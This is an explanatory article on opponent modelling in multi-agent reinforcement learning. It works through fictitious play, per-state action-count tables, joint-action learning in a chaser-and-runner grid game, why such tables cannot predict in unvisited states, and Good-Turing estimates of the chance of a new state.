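# Opponent modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why action counts do not generalise to unvisited states, and what does

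## Predicting other agents while learning to act

Opponent modelling means building a model that predicts how another agent will behave. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and picks actions to reach a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a driverless car. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes the model as a function that takes in some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the other agent. Game theorists were using simple models of this kind by 1951. Researchers have since built them for poker, negotiation, simulated robot soccer and road traffic, mostly because an agent that knows what the others are about to do can choose a better action.

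The word "opponent" is slightly misleading because it can refer to any other agent, friendly or hostile. A robot that helps to carry a table is an opponent in this sense. Albrecht and Stone trace the term to early work on competitive games such as chess. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) use it in the broader sense in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, as do Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) prefer the neutral "agent modelling" in their textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but the older name remains in use. The agent that makes the predictions and acts on them is called the modelling agent.

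### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state, which is a full description of the situation (in a board game, the position of every piece), and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to get as much reward as possible over time.

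Taking a small reward now can mean missing a large one later, so reward over time is defined as the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward. Later rewards usually count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Albrecht and colleagues also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the game stops after any given step.

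Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent aims for the highest expected return, which is the average return over many runs. In the textbook's example, a Mars rover can drive down a steep slope to its base. Half the time it arrives and gets a reward of 10, and half the time it falls off a cliff and gets −10, so the route has an expected return of zero. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to try actions, including some that look poor, and see what follows.

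### When several agents act at once

The usual framework for more than one agent is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953. It has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. At every step, all the agents see the state and simultaneously choose actions, which together form the joint action. The state and the joint action determine the probability of each possible next state and the reward each agent receives. The agents' rewards may be exactly opposed, as in chess, identical, as in a team, or anything in between.

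Littman introduced the framework to reinforcement learning in 1994, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* ("Markov game" is another name for the framework). In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls wanting to apply reinforcement learning to "sumo", a video game designed by his mentor David Ackley. The existing mathematics assumed a single learner in an environment that stays the same, so any second player had to be treated as part of that environment.

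Rock-paper-scissors shows the problem with treating other players as part of the environment. Suppose an agent plays rock twice, beating scissors once and losing to paper once. If it records only its own action, rock has an average value of zero, which tells the agent nothing useful. If it records both players' actions, it learns that rock earns 1 against scissors and loses 1 against paper. These are joint-action values. A joint-action value is the modelling agent's expected return when all agents take a given combination of actions in a given state.

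To choose an action using joint-action values, the agent also needs a probability for each action the opponent might take, because it controls only its own part of the combination. If an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, weighting the joint-action values by those probabilities gives 0 for rock, +0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. Paper is the best response, meaning the action with the highest expected return against the predicted behaviour of the others. If the opponent had favoured scissors, the best response would have been rock, even though the joint-action values were the same.

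In most games of interest, the other agents are learning too. Agents keep adapting to one another, so a policy that was a best response earlier may be a poor one now. To any one agent, the environment itself seems to change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues treat this problem as central to multi-agent learning. They also note that single-agent methods suffice if the opponents are not learning, because a player that never changes is part of the environment. An explicit model of the opponent is therefore optional, with drawbacks as well as benefits, and many systems manage without one.

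Joint-action values estimate the return from each combination of actions, while a separate opponent model predicts the opponent's next action. Much of what the agent has learned about these values still applies against a new opponent, but not all of it, because the return also depends on what the opponent does in later steps.

### Assuming the worst, or predicting

An agent can choose actions without knowing anything about its opponent by assuming that the opponent will do whatever hurts it most. This is the minimax principle, which long dominated programs for chess and similar games. The agent picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which guarantees it a minimum outcome that game theorists call its security level. Minimax can also be regarded as an opponent model whose prediction is fixed in advance. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which describes a software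 library for multi-agent learning, groups minimax methods, which predict the opponents' worst-case joint action, with methods that fit one model to each agent.

Littman measured how much performance is lost in exchange for the guarantee, using a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained two policies with minimax-Q, a learning method that assumes a worst-case opponent, and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's action. One of each pair learned against a player that moved at random, and the other against a learner of its own kind. After a million steps he froze all four policies and tested each against the random player, a hand-built player that followed simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a new challenger trained to beat that policy.

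| Frozen policy | Games finished in 100,000 steps against the random player | Games won against the hand-built player | Games won against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 6,500 | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 7,200 | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 11,300 | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 8,600 | 76.3% | 0% |

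All four learners beat the random player in more than 99% of finished games. The Q-learner trained against that player finished 11,300 games in the time its minimax counterpart needed for 6,500. The minimax learner's cautious policy scores more slowly because it guards against clever replies that a random player rarely finds. However, the Q-learner trained on random play won only about a quarter of its games against the hand-built player. Neither Q-learner won a single game against its challenger, because Q-learning settles on predictable play and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence.

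The 76.3% result is somewhat suspect. Albrecht and colleagues explain it by the Q-learner's ability to exploit weaknesses in the hand-built player. Littman says that the policy had found, "by luck", a perfect defence against that player, and that a slightly different opponent would have reversed the result. The policy had never played the hand-built player in training, so it can hardly have learned that player's weaknesses. The experiment, in which none of the four policies predicted its opponent's actions, does show that the worst-case assumption misses possible gains against weak players, and that tuning a policy to one opponent is risky when it may face another.

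Predicting an opponent is an attempt to obtain those gains deliberately. Real players make mistakes, run out of computing time and fall into habits, and Albrecht and Stone cite work from the 1980s and 1990s on chess-like games that tried to beat minimax by exploiting such limits. This approach depends on the assumption that more accurate estimates of the opponent will produce better play, which Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, call so universal that authors rarely state it. They add that many studies never test it, and report the accuracy of the model when they should report the results of the games. Better estimates may not always improve play, because an agent that moves to exploit a weakness may expose one of its own, and exploiting a weakness immediately can alert the opponent and forfeit a larger gain later.

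### What to predict

The most direct thing to predict about an opponent is its next action. Policy reconstruction does this by fitting a model of another agent's policy to its observed actions, and Albrecht and colleagues call it the most common type of agent modelling in the field. A learner can also predict the opponent's goal, such as the place it is trying to reach, or its type, meaning which of several known classes of behaviour it belongs to, such as "aggressive" or "defensive". A soccer robot that can tell it faces a defensive team can switch to a strategy prepared for defensive teams without predicting individual moves. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) adds a team's collective strategy to the list.

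Which prediction target is most useful depends on the game. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues contrast rock-paper-scissors, where only the opponent's next action matters, with chess, where strong play depends on anticipating future positions. Their system learns a weighted mixture of several predictions, including the opponent's observations and the modelling agent's future rewards, and the weights can differ between games.

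Predicting an opponent's goal does not always help. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained an agent to guess which piece of food a rival was heading for on an 11 by 11 grid with limited vision. The guesses gave it an advantage over an agent without them, even against a food-seeking rival it had not met in training. In well-trained cases, the advantage disappeared against a rival that simply tracked the agent, because such a rival has no destination on the map and acts according to where the other player is.

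### A chaser and a runner

A small pursuit game illustrates the problem. Researchers have used pursuit on a grid to study multi-agent systems since the mid-1980s. In the original version, four predators had to surround one prey, according to *Adapting the Predator-Prey Game Theoretic Environment to Army Tactical Edge Scenarios* (2018). The prey in such games often follows a fixed rule. In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, it stays put with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves in a random direction, but it cancels any move that would bring it within a predator's range.

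A chaser and a runner move on a 10 by 10 grid surrounded by walls. The chaser is the modelling agent. At each step, both agents simultaneously choose to move one cell up, down, left or right, or to stay where they are. The chaser earns a reward of 1 when it lands on the runner's cell and 0 otherwise. The state is the pair of positions, so there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 states, including the 100 in which both agents occupy the same cell.

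The runner follows a fixed rule:

- It steps horizontally away from the chaser.
- If the two share a column, or a wall blocks that step, it steps vertically away.
- If neither is possible, it stays. (When the two share a row, no vertical step counts as "away".)

When the runner is in the middle of the grid with the chaser three columns to its left, it steps right. When it is against the right-hand wall with the chaser to its left and lower down, it steps up. In the top right corner, it stays still. Across all 10,000 pairs, the rule produces a step left or right in 7,200, a step up or down in 2,016, and no movement in 784.

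The chaser sees both positions and every move the runner makes, but it does not know the runner's rule. If it did, it could enter the runner's row and walk towards the runner, which would retreat along the row to the wall and stop there, because no step counts as away. Once the chaser is in the row, the chase takes at most nine steps. A chaser that assumed the worst would expect the runner to dodge up or down at the wall, so it would have no reason to trust this plan.

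A person watching the game would grasp the rule, or something close to it, from a few dozen moves. Forty moves, even if each came from a different position pair, cover only 0.4% of the 10,000 pairs, so a learner that counts the runner's moves separately for each pair would have no record for the other 9,960. What does the person assume that lets them predict the runner's moves in those pairs?

Albrecht and Stone list the assumptions that modelling methods make about the other agent, and several apply here. The person assumes that the runner does much the same thing every time it is in the same situation, and that its behaviour does not change during the game. Both assumptions hold for this runner, but they would not hold for one that randomised or learned. On their own, they only justify predicting that the runner will repeat itself in a state where someone has already watched it. To predict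 its action in a new state, the person must also assume that the runner responds to some aspects of the situation and ignores others. This runner responds to which side the chaser is on and whether a wall is in the way, and its exact row and column matter only because they affect these two things. Researchers call such a shared, measurable property of states a feature. A designer may give the learner its features, or the learner may have to discover them. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable if the relevant factors are unknown and the method cannot recover them from the history.

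Forty moves may not show which aspects of the situation matter. Suppose the chaser was to the left of the runner the whole time, out in the open, and the runner stepped right on every move. "Always step right" then fits the record as well as "step away from the chaser". A person would immediately pick the second rule, because people assume that something being chased wants to get away. The chaser won't assume this unless a designer builds it in or the chaser has learned it from earlier experience.

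## Counting an opponent's actions in each state

The simplest opponent models assume nothing about what the other agent wants. They count its past actions and use the counts to predict its next one. The best-known is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951 for games that the same players repeat with no change of state. Before each round, a player works out the share of past rounds in which its opponent took each action, treats those shares as the opponent's probabilities for the coming round, and plays the best response to them.

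### Fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors

Albrecht and colleagues describe two rock-paper-scissors players who both use this rule, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Before the first round there is nothing to count, so each player gives the opponent's three moves equal probability. Every move then has an expected reward of zero. Both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, so they open with rock. Because they start alike and follow the same rules, they make the same move in every round.

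| Round | Predicted chance of rock, paper, scissors | Expected reward of rock, paper, scissors | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | Paper |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | −0.50, 0.50, 0 | Paper |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | Paper |
| 5 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | −0.75, 0.25, 0.50 | Scissors |
| 10 | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 0.22, −0.44, 0.22 | Rock |

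After one round of rock, both players forecast rock with certainty, so they switch to paper. After three rounds of paper, scissors is the best reply, and both play it from round 5 to round 9. Under these rules, each run of identical moves is two rounds longer than the one before (one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, nine papers and so on), because changing the best reply takes more rounds as the record grows.

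After 10,000 rounds, each player has chosen rock 34.0% of the time, paper 32.7% and scissors 33.3%. The shares are approaching one third each, the game's only Nash equilibrium (a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone), but the play never settles. Round 10,000 is the last in a run of 199 rocks, and an outsider who noticed the run could have won nearly all of those rounds with paper. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) notes that, in general, fictitious play can find an equilibrium that requires random play but cannot play it, because it always picks one best action.

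Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the shares converge in this way in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Bowling and Veloso add fully cooperative games, and games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating actions that are worse whatever the others do. Convergence is not guaranteed in general. If the players' actions do settle, they settle on a Nash equilibrium.

Even in cooperative games, agents that count each other's actions can fail to coordinate if they break ties badly. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) describes two agents who earn a reward only if both go left or both go right. Each starts out thinking the other is equally likely to go either way, so it picks at random. If they match, each expects the other to repeat its choice, and they keep matching from then on. If they don't match,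 each expects the other to repeat its choice, so both switch sides and miss again. Each has now seen the other go left once and right once, so both pick at random again. Agents that broke ties in a fixed order could keep switching sides forever, so Boutilier requires a random choice between equally good responses.

### A separate tally for each state

Fictitious play has no states, and most games do. A runner who steps right when the chaser is on its left may step left when the chaser is on its right, and one tally for the whole game would blur the two habits together. The remedy is to keep a tally for each state. Write C(s, a) for the number of times the opponent took action a in state s. The predicted probability is that count divided by the total for the state:

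π̂(a | s) = C(s, a) / Σ C(s, a′), where the sum runs over all the opponent's actions a′.

The count table for the chaser and the runner has one counter for each of the runner's five actions in each of 10,000 states, or 50,000 counters, all starting at zero. Suppose the chaser has met one particular pair of positions three times, and the runner stepped right each time. The table then predicts "right" with probability 3/3, or 100%. Because this runner always does the same thing in the same position, one visit would have been enough to get that state right. For a state with no visits, the fraction is 0/0, and the usual convention is to predict equal probabilities for all five actions.

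A variant starts every counter at 1 instead of 0. After one observed step to the right, it predicts "right" with probability 2/6, or 33%, while the plain formula predicts 100%. Albrecht and colleagues call the added ones pseudocounts. They represent a prior belief that no policy is more likely than another (a Dirichlet distribution). The two versions converge as observations accumulate, so the choice matters mostly in states that the modelling agent has rarely seen.

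Reinforcement learning researchers began using per-state counts of an opponent's actions in the late 1990s. Uther and Veloso's *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, written in 1997 and issued as a technical report in 2003, introduced Opponent Modelling Q-learning for purely competitive games. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied the same idea in fully cooperative games in 1998, under the name "joint action learners". Bowling and Veloso treat the two as one algorithm, part of a family of methods that combine a rule for learning values from experience with a way of solving the small game that the agents face in each state. Minimax-Q, another member of the family, solves that game by assuming the opponent will do whatever is worst for the agent, while opponent modelling uses the action counts to estimate what the opponent will do.

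### Learning the counts and the values together

Albrecht and colleagues give the modern textbook version, joint-action learning with agent modelling. The modelling agent keeps two tables. One holds the opponent's action counts, and the other holds the joint-action values Q(s, a, b), where a is the agent's own action and b the opponent's. All the values start at zero. At every time step the agent goes through the following cycle:

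1. It observes the current state s.
2. For each of its own actions a, it takes the joint-action values for every possible reply b, weights them by the predicted probabilities, and adds them up: AV(s, a) = Σ Q(s, a, b) π̂(b | s).
3. It chooses the action with the highest total, which is the best response. With a small probability it picks a random action instead, so that it keeps trying things.
4. It sees what the opponent did, the reward r and the next state s′, and adds one to the counter for the opponent's action in s.
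5. It moves the value of the joint action that actually occurred part of the way towards a new estimate: Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + α [r + γ max AV(s′, a′) − Q(s, a, b)].

The learning rate α sets the size of the update. The bracket in step 5 compares the old value with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

The last move of a chase illustrates the cycle. The runner is against the right-hand wall, with the chaser next to it in the same row. The runner stays put, and the chaser happens to step right and earns its first reward of 1. With α = 0.1 and every other value still at zero, the value of "chaser right, runner stays" in that state rises from 0 to 0.1. In the next chase, the chaser is one column further back and both agents step right. That step earns no reward but leads to the state whose value was just updated, so with γ = 0.9, the value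 of the earlier joint action rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The reward's effect on the values spreads backwards one step at a time, so it takes many chases to reach positions on the far side of the grid.

The opponent model affects the choice of action in the current state and, through AV(s′, a′), the estimated value of the next state. If the table had predicted that the runner would dodge upwards at the wall, the 0.009 would have been lower or zero. An error in one state's tally can therefore lower or raise the values of the states that lead to it.

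An example from Uther and Veloso shows the arithmetic of step 2. The modelling agent has two possible moves and the opponent has three. The entries are joint-action values, and the percentages come from the tally.

| Opponent's move | Predicted probability | Value of the agent's move 1 | Value of the agent's move 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 500 | 175 |
| B | 30% | 150 | 450 |
| C | 50% | 375 | 200 |
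| Weighted total | | 332.5 | 270 |

Move 1 is worth 0.2 × 500 + 0.3 × 150 + 0.5 × 375 = 332.5, and move 2 is worth 270, so the agent plays move 1. Given the same values, minimax-Q would play move 1 with probability 0.53 and move 2 with probability 0.47. That mixture guarantees an expected 292 whatever the opponent does, and it would average about 303 against the predicted opponent. Trusting the prediction therefore gains about 30 points on average if the prediction is right, but if the opponent always plays B, move 1 yields only 150.

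Small errors in the prediction do no harm in this example. The agent predicts that the opponent will play B 30% of the time. If A and C keep their relative frequencies, move 2 becomes the better choice only when the opponent plays B more than 42% of the time. Up to that point, the agent makes the same choice it would make with perfect knowledge. More accurate probabilities improve play only when they change the agent's choice.

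With more than one opponent, the textbook version keeps a separate table of action counts for each and multiplies the predictions together, while the version in Bowling and Veloso counts combinations of the opponents' actions. If two opponents always move together, half the time both to the left and half the time both to the right, separate tables give each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, including the two that never happen. A table of combinations gives the right probabilities but needs many more counters. Ten opponents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations per state, compared with 50 counters for separate tables. With either method, the table of joint-action values grows as fast as the table of combinations.

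### Tests in soccer and foraging

Uther and Veloso tested their learner in Hexcer, a soccer game on a board of hexagonal cells. Two players move at the same time, each to one of six neighbouring cells. A player that reaches the ball carries it. When both try to enter the same cell, chance decides who succeeds, and that player takes the ball if either of them had it. Play ends when the ball reaches a goal. Littman had frozen his policies before testing them, but Uther and Veloso let both players keep learning during the tests. They ran each pairing 20 times, with 100,000 games in each run. The figures below give the average share of games that Opponent Modelling Q-learning won.

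| Opponent Modelling Q-learning against | First 50,000 games | Second 50,000 games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Minimax-Q | 68% | 57% | 62% |
| Prioritized sweeping | 13% | 16% | 14% |

The counting learner beat both ordinary Q-learning and minimax-Q. It won 60% of the first-half games against Q-learning, but the result varied so much between repetitions (a standard deviation of 23 percentage points) that the difference was not statistically significant. Uther and Veloso write that Q-learning learned slightly faster at the start, which is hard to reconcile with its 40% share of those games. Minimax-Q cannot identify a good position until the opponent has tried every reply, so they gave untried entries the lowest value already seen for the same move. They called the method almost useless without this change.

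Uther and Veloso attribute the advantage of counting over Q-learning to speed. When the opponent changes its habits, the new counts shift the values of the agent's actions at once, whereas Q-learning has to relearn those values gradually. This is convincing for states with few visits, but less so for states with many. Suppose an opponent has gone left 1,000 times in a state and then switches to the right for good. The estimated probability of "right" reaches 50% only after another 1,000 visits, while a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 discards 90% of its old estimate within 22 visits.

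Prioritized sweeping won 86% of its games against the counting learner, and about 90% against each of the others. It records how often each action has led from one state to another, and after every move it recalculates the values that the new information affects most. In the first games of ordinary value learning, almost every update changes nothing, because all the values are still zero and only the final step of a game carries a reward. Prioritized sweeping keeps the whole record and uses it as soon as a reward appears. It also had two updates per move. Slow learning of values evidently held the counting learner back more than poor prediction did. However, Uther and Veloso class prioritized sweeping as another method that uses some form of opponent modelling, so the result does not show that predicting opponents is unimportant.

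The textbook's test uses level-based foraging, a cooperative task in which agents move around a grid to collect items, some of which need the combined skill of several agents. Albrecht and colleagues compared joint-action learning with count tables against independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the others, and central Q-learning, which treats the team as a single agent with a very long list of actions. All three used the same learning rate and schedule of random exploration, over 50 training runs. The agents with count tables reached the best joint policy after about 500,000 time steps on average, compared with about 600,000 for independent learners. Central Q-learning was also slower than the counting method. The count-table agents' returns varied less between runs, which Albrecht and colleagues attribute to steadier targets in step 5. Counting therefore took about a sixth fewer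 time steps than independent learning, but on one small task in which every agent learned by the same method and had an interest in becoming predictable to its partner.

### When the counts match the true policy

According to Albrecht and colleagues, the count table converges to the opponent's real policy if that policy is fixed or eventually settles, it depends only on the current state, and the modelling agent observes every state-action pair infinitely often. Convergence then follows from the law of large numbers. The accuracy of the estimate in each state depends on the number of visits to that state. If the opponent takes an action half the time, the typical error is about 16 percentage points after 10 visits, 5 points after 100 and 1.6 points after 1,000.

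A table of action counts for each state can predict poorly, even with unlimited data, if the opponent's policy depends on more than the state. For example, if an opponent alternates between left and right each time it returns to the same position, the counts converge to 50% for each, although its last move there would predict the next one perfectly. One solution is to make recent history part of the state. A program in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to write game-playing policies as computer code, does this by counting which move the opponent made after each sequence of the opponent's recent moves. It keeps separate tables for sequences of different lengths and makes no prediction from a sequence it has not seen. Longer sequences capture subtler habits, but with three moves there are 9 possible sequences of length two and 243 of length five, so the same number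 of observations is spread over many more rows.

Counting also requires the modelling agent to see which state the opponent was in and what it did there. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) contrasts games such as poker with games in which everything is visible, where counting works against an opponent with a fixed policy. A poker player who folds does not show their cards, so an observer cannot tell which decision point to count the fold under. Boutilier addresses a milder version of the problem, in which actions sometimes fail. If an agent that tries to go left ends up on the right 10% of the time, a partner who sees it on the right cannot be sure what it intended. Boutilier therefore replaces the count with an estimate of how likely each intended action was, given the outcome.

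### Opponents that change

Other agents in multi-agent learning are usually learning too, so the requirement of a fixed policy tends to fail during training. The standard adjustment is a recency window, which counts only the latest observations. Albrecht and colleagues suggest, as an example, using up to the ten most recent actions in each state. The agent stores the last m actions in order. When a new action arrives, the agent adds one to that action's counter and subtracts one from the counter of the action that drops out of the window.

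The window size trades off noise against delay. With a window of ten, every estimate is a multiple of 10%, and a steady opponent will seem to fluctuate. With a window of 1,000, the fluctuations are small, but after an abrupt change in the opponent's policy, the estimate will include old actions until 1,000 more observations have come in. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates an observer that watches a learner choose repeatedly among several options and estimates the learner's current choice probabilities from its last 20, 50 or 100 choices. The error in these estimates comes from both sampling noise and drift in the learner's policy. The paper does not guarantee that the estimates are accurate, because the policy can change within the window.

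When a window applies to each state separately, the table also treats observations of very different ages as equally recent. Ten visits to a common state may span a few minutes of play, while ten visits to a rare one may go back to the beginning of training, when the opponent behaved quite differently.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* includes an experiment in which two cars meet repeatedly, and each chooses to go or to yield. If both go they crash, and if both yield nobody gets through. The experiment compares three versions of an agent that differ only in how they model the opponent. The first has no model, the second assumes the worst, and the third predicts the opponent's action from how often it has recently gone or yielded. The versions learned differently, as measured by the share of episodes in which exactly one car got through. The version that assumes the worst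 must allow for a crash whenever it goes, even against a driver who always yields.

A window can matter in such a game because old actions drop out of the count. Suppose the opponent always goes for the first 5,000 episodes and then always yields. With a window of 1,000 episodes, the predicted chance of yielding passes 50% after 500 episodes of yielding and reaches 100% after 1,000. A tally of the whole history would reach 50% only after 5,000 episodes of yielding. The experiment does not isolate this effect, because only one of its three versions counts actions.

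Forgetting also makes the modelling agent easier to mislead. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies how an opponent can exploit players who choose their actions from counts of its past moves, with or without a window. An opponent that knows the rule and has seen the same moves can predict the count-based player's next action, except where ties are broken at random. In rock-paper-scissors, it can win almost every round. Where the best reply depends on which of two actions is more common, an opponent can change the forecast from a window of ten with six false moves, but would need hundreds if the player used a full history of 1,000 rounds in which one action dominated.

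## Why counts say nothing about a state not yet visited

Every version of the count table, with or without pseudocounts or a recency window, predicts the opponent's action in a state only from visits to that state. For an unvisited state, it can only return a default prediction, such as equal probabilities. A cleverer way of fitting the table can't make it use visits to other states, because of how the table's probabilities enter the standard measure of fit.

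### Fitting a table to observed actions

That measure is the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the actions the opponent actually took. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means choosing the values that make this probability as high as possible. Taking the logarithm turns a product over observations into a sum:

log L = Σ C(s, a) log p(a | s), where the sum runs over all states s and all the opponent's actions a.

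The table has a separate set of probabilities for each state. Each set must add up to 1, but nothing links one set to another. The sum therefore splits into one part per state, and in a visited state the best probability for each action is the fraction of visits on which the opponent took it. In an unvisited state every count is zero, so that state's part of the sum is zero and the fit is the same whatever the probabilities there are.

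Suppose the chaser has watched 40 of the runner's moves, each from a different pair of positions. A table that gives probability 1 to each observed move has a log-likelihood of 0, the highest possible. Its score is the same whether it predicts that in the other 9,960 pairs the runner will step away from the chaser, stand still or walk straight into the chaser. Even among tables that name a single action for each pair, 5^9,960 fit the record perfectly. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out the same tie for a learner that copies an expert, and note that maximum likelihood supplies no rule for breaking it. Giving every action equal probability in the unseen pairs is a convention that the programmer adds.

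More data from other states does not help, because it only adds likelihood terms that do not contain the missing probabilities. Observations in one state can inform a prediction in another only if the two states share a parameter. If the model used a single probability that the runner steps away, all 40 moves would help to fit it, and it would apply in the other 9,960 pairs too.

Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, make the same point geometrically. A table is a linear model with one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The features of two different states never overlap, so a learner cannot infer from demonstrations how to act in a state they do not include. When features do overlap, what the model learns in one state can apply to another. Overlap alone is not enough, because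 if every state had identical features, the model could not distinguish a state where the runner goes left from one where it goes right.

### A prior changes the default

Pseudocounts fill the empty rows with numbers, but observations in other states don't change those numbers. Adding 1 to every counter gives each of the runner's five actions a probability of 1/5 in an unvisited state. If a designer expects runners to freeze, and starts "stay" at 6 and the other four actions at 1, the probability of "stay" in an unvisited state is 60%. It is still 60% after the runner has been observed stepping right once in each of 40 other states.

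In Bayesian terms, the designer has chosen an independent Dirichlet prior for each state. The prior over the whole policy is then a product with one factor per state, and so is the likelihood. Bayes' rule therefore updates each factor separately. The likelihood factor for an unvisited state is 1, so the belief about that state stays at its prior, however much play occurs elsewhere.

Poker research has used very different defaults. A poker player bases each decision on an information set, which is everything the player can see at that point (its own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far). *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2022) contrasts two priors. An earlier approach gave every action in every information set a Dirichlet parameter of 2, so the average strategy under the prior chose all actions equally often. The newer approach centres the prior on a Nash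 equilibrium, so the agent starts by expecting competent play, which is a much better guess about most opponents than random play. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) interprets Dirichlet parameters as though the agent had already seen each action a certain number of times.

If the priors are independent, evidence from one information set does not change the default prediction in another. An agent that defaults to equilibrium play still expects it in the hands it has not seen, even if the opponent folds too often in the hands it has. Any knowledge in a row with no counts came from the designer or from the program that computed the equilibrium. In a small enough game, a designer could write "steps away from the chaser" into the prior for all 10,000 states, but this would mean solving the prediction problem by hand.

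*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) used independent Dirichlet priors for Leduc hold'em, a reduced poker game with a six-card deck, and a prior supplied by an expert for the full game of Texas hold'em.

### How fast the states multiply

If a state consists of n variables that can each take m values, there are up to mⁿ states. The 10,000 states of the chaser and the runner come from four variables with ten values each. Albrecht and Stone also give mⁿ as the number of separate action distributions a modelling agent may have to store.

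Suppose we draw 1,000 observations uniformly and independently from those states. The probability that a given state is not among them is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%, which is also the chance that the next state is new. The table below repeats the calculation for slightly more complex games.

| Game on the 10 by 10 grid | Variables | States | Chance that the next state is new after 1,000 observations | Observations needed to cut that chance to 10% |
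|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser and one runner | 4 | 10,000 | 90.5% | 23,000 |
| The same, with ten possible energy levels for the runner | 5 | 100,000 | 99.0% | 230,000 |
| Chaser and two runners | 6 | 1 million | 99.9% | 2.3 million |
| Chaser and three runners | 8 | 100 million | 99.999% | 230 million |

Including the energy level in the table multiplies the observations needed by ten, even if the runner ignores it. Leaving out a variable that the opponent responds to makes the predictions wrong, but including one that it ignores slows learning because the same observations are spread over more rows. Albrecht and Stone describe this trade-off for tables that condition on the history of play.

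Irrelevant differences between states waste experience. In Uther and Veloso's hexagonal soccer game, for example, an agent with the ball in the middle of the field and the opponent well behind it can score every time by heading straight for the goal, wherever exactly the opponent is. But if the opponent's position changes by a single cell, the agent is in a new state, and if it has never been in that state, it does not know how to behave. The agent ought to learn one concept, "opponent behind", but with a table it has to learn the same lesson separately for each of the opponent's positions. Uther and Veloso call the inability to generalise "not good" for a single agent and "disastrous" when there are several, because each additional agent multiplies the number of states and its exact location often doesn't matter.

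Their example applies to the table of values as much as to the table of counts. Albrecht and colleagues also compare the two in their textbook, writing that action frequencies, like tabular value functions, cannot generalise to states in which the other agents' actions have not been observed. They give this as the reason for replacing the counts with neural networks.

### Estimating the chance of a new state

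In real play, some states occur much more often than others. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 states account for 90% of play and the other 9,900 share the remaining 10% equally. After 1,000 independent observations, the agent will have visited about 200 states, or 2% of the total. But the chance that the next state is new is only about 10%, because the table already has rows for nearly all the common states.

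Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, meaning the total probability of everything not yet seen in the sample. It depends on how often each state occurs, which the agent usually does not know. In 1953 I. J. Good published a simple estimate, which statisticians also credit to Alan Turing. It is the number of states seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, so the agent does not need to know how many states exist. In the example above, about 99 states would appear once in 1,000 observations, giving an estimate of 9.9%, almost exactly the true value. With even play over all 10,000 states, about 905 would appear once, giving 90.5%.

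Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why the estimate works. If one observation is removed from the sample and treated as the next to arrive, it counts as new only if its state appears nowhere else in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate is the fraction of observations that count as new when each is removed in turn. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error for n independent observations is at worst about 0.61/n, so after 1,000 observations the typical error is no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

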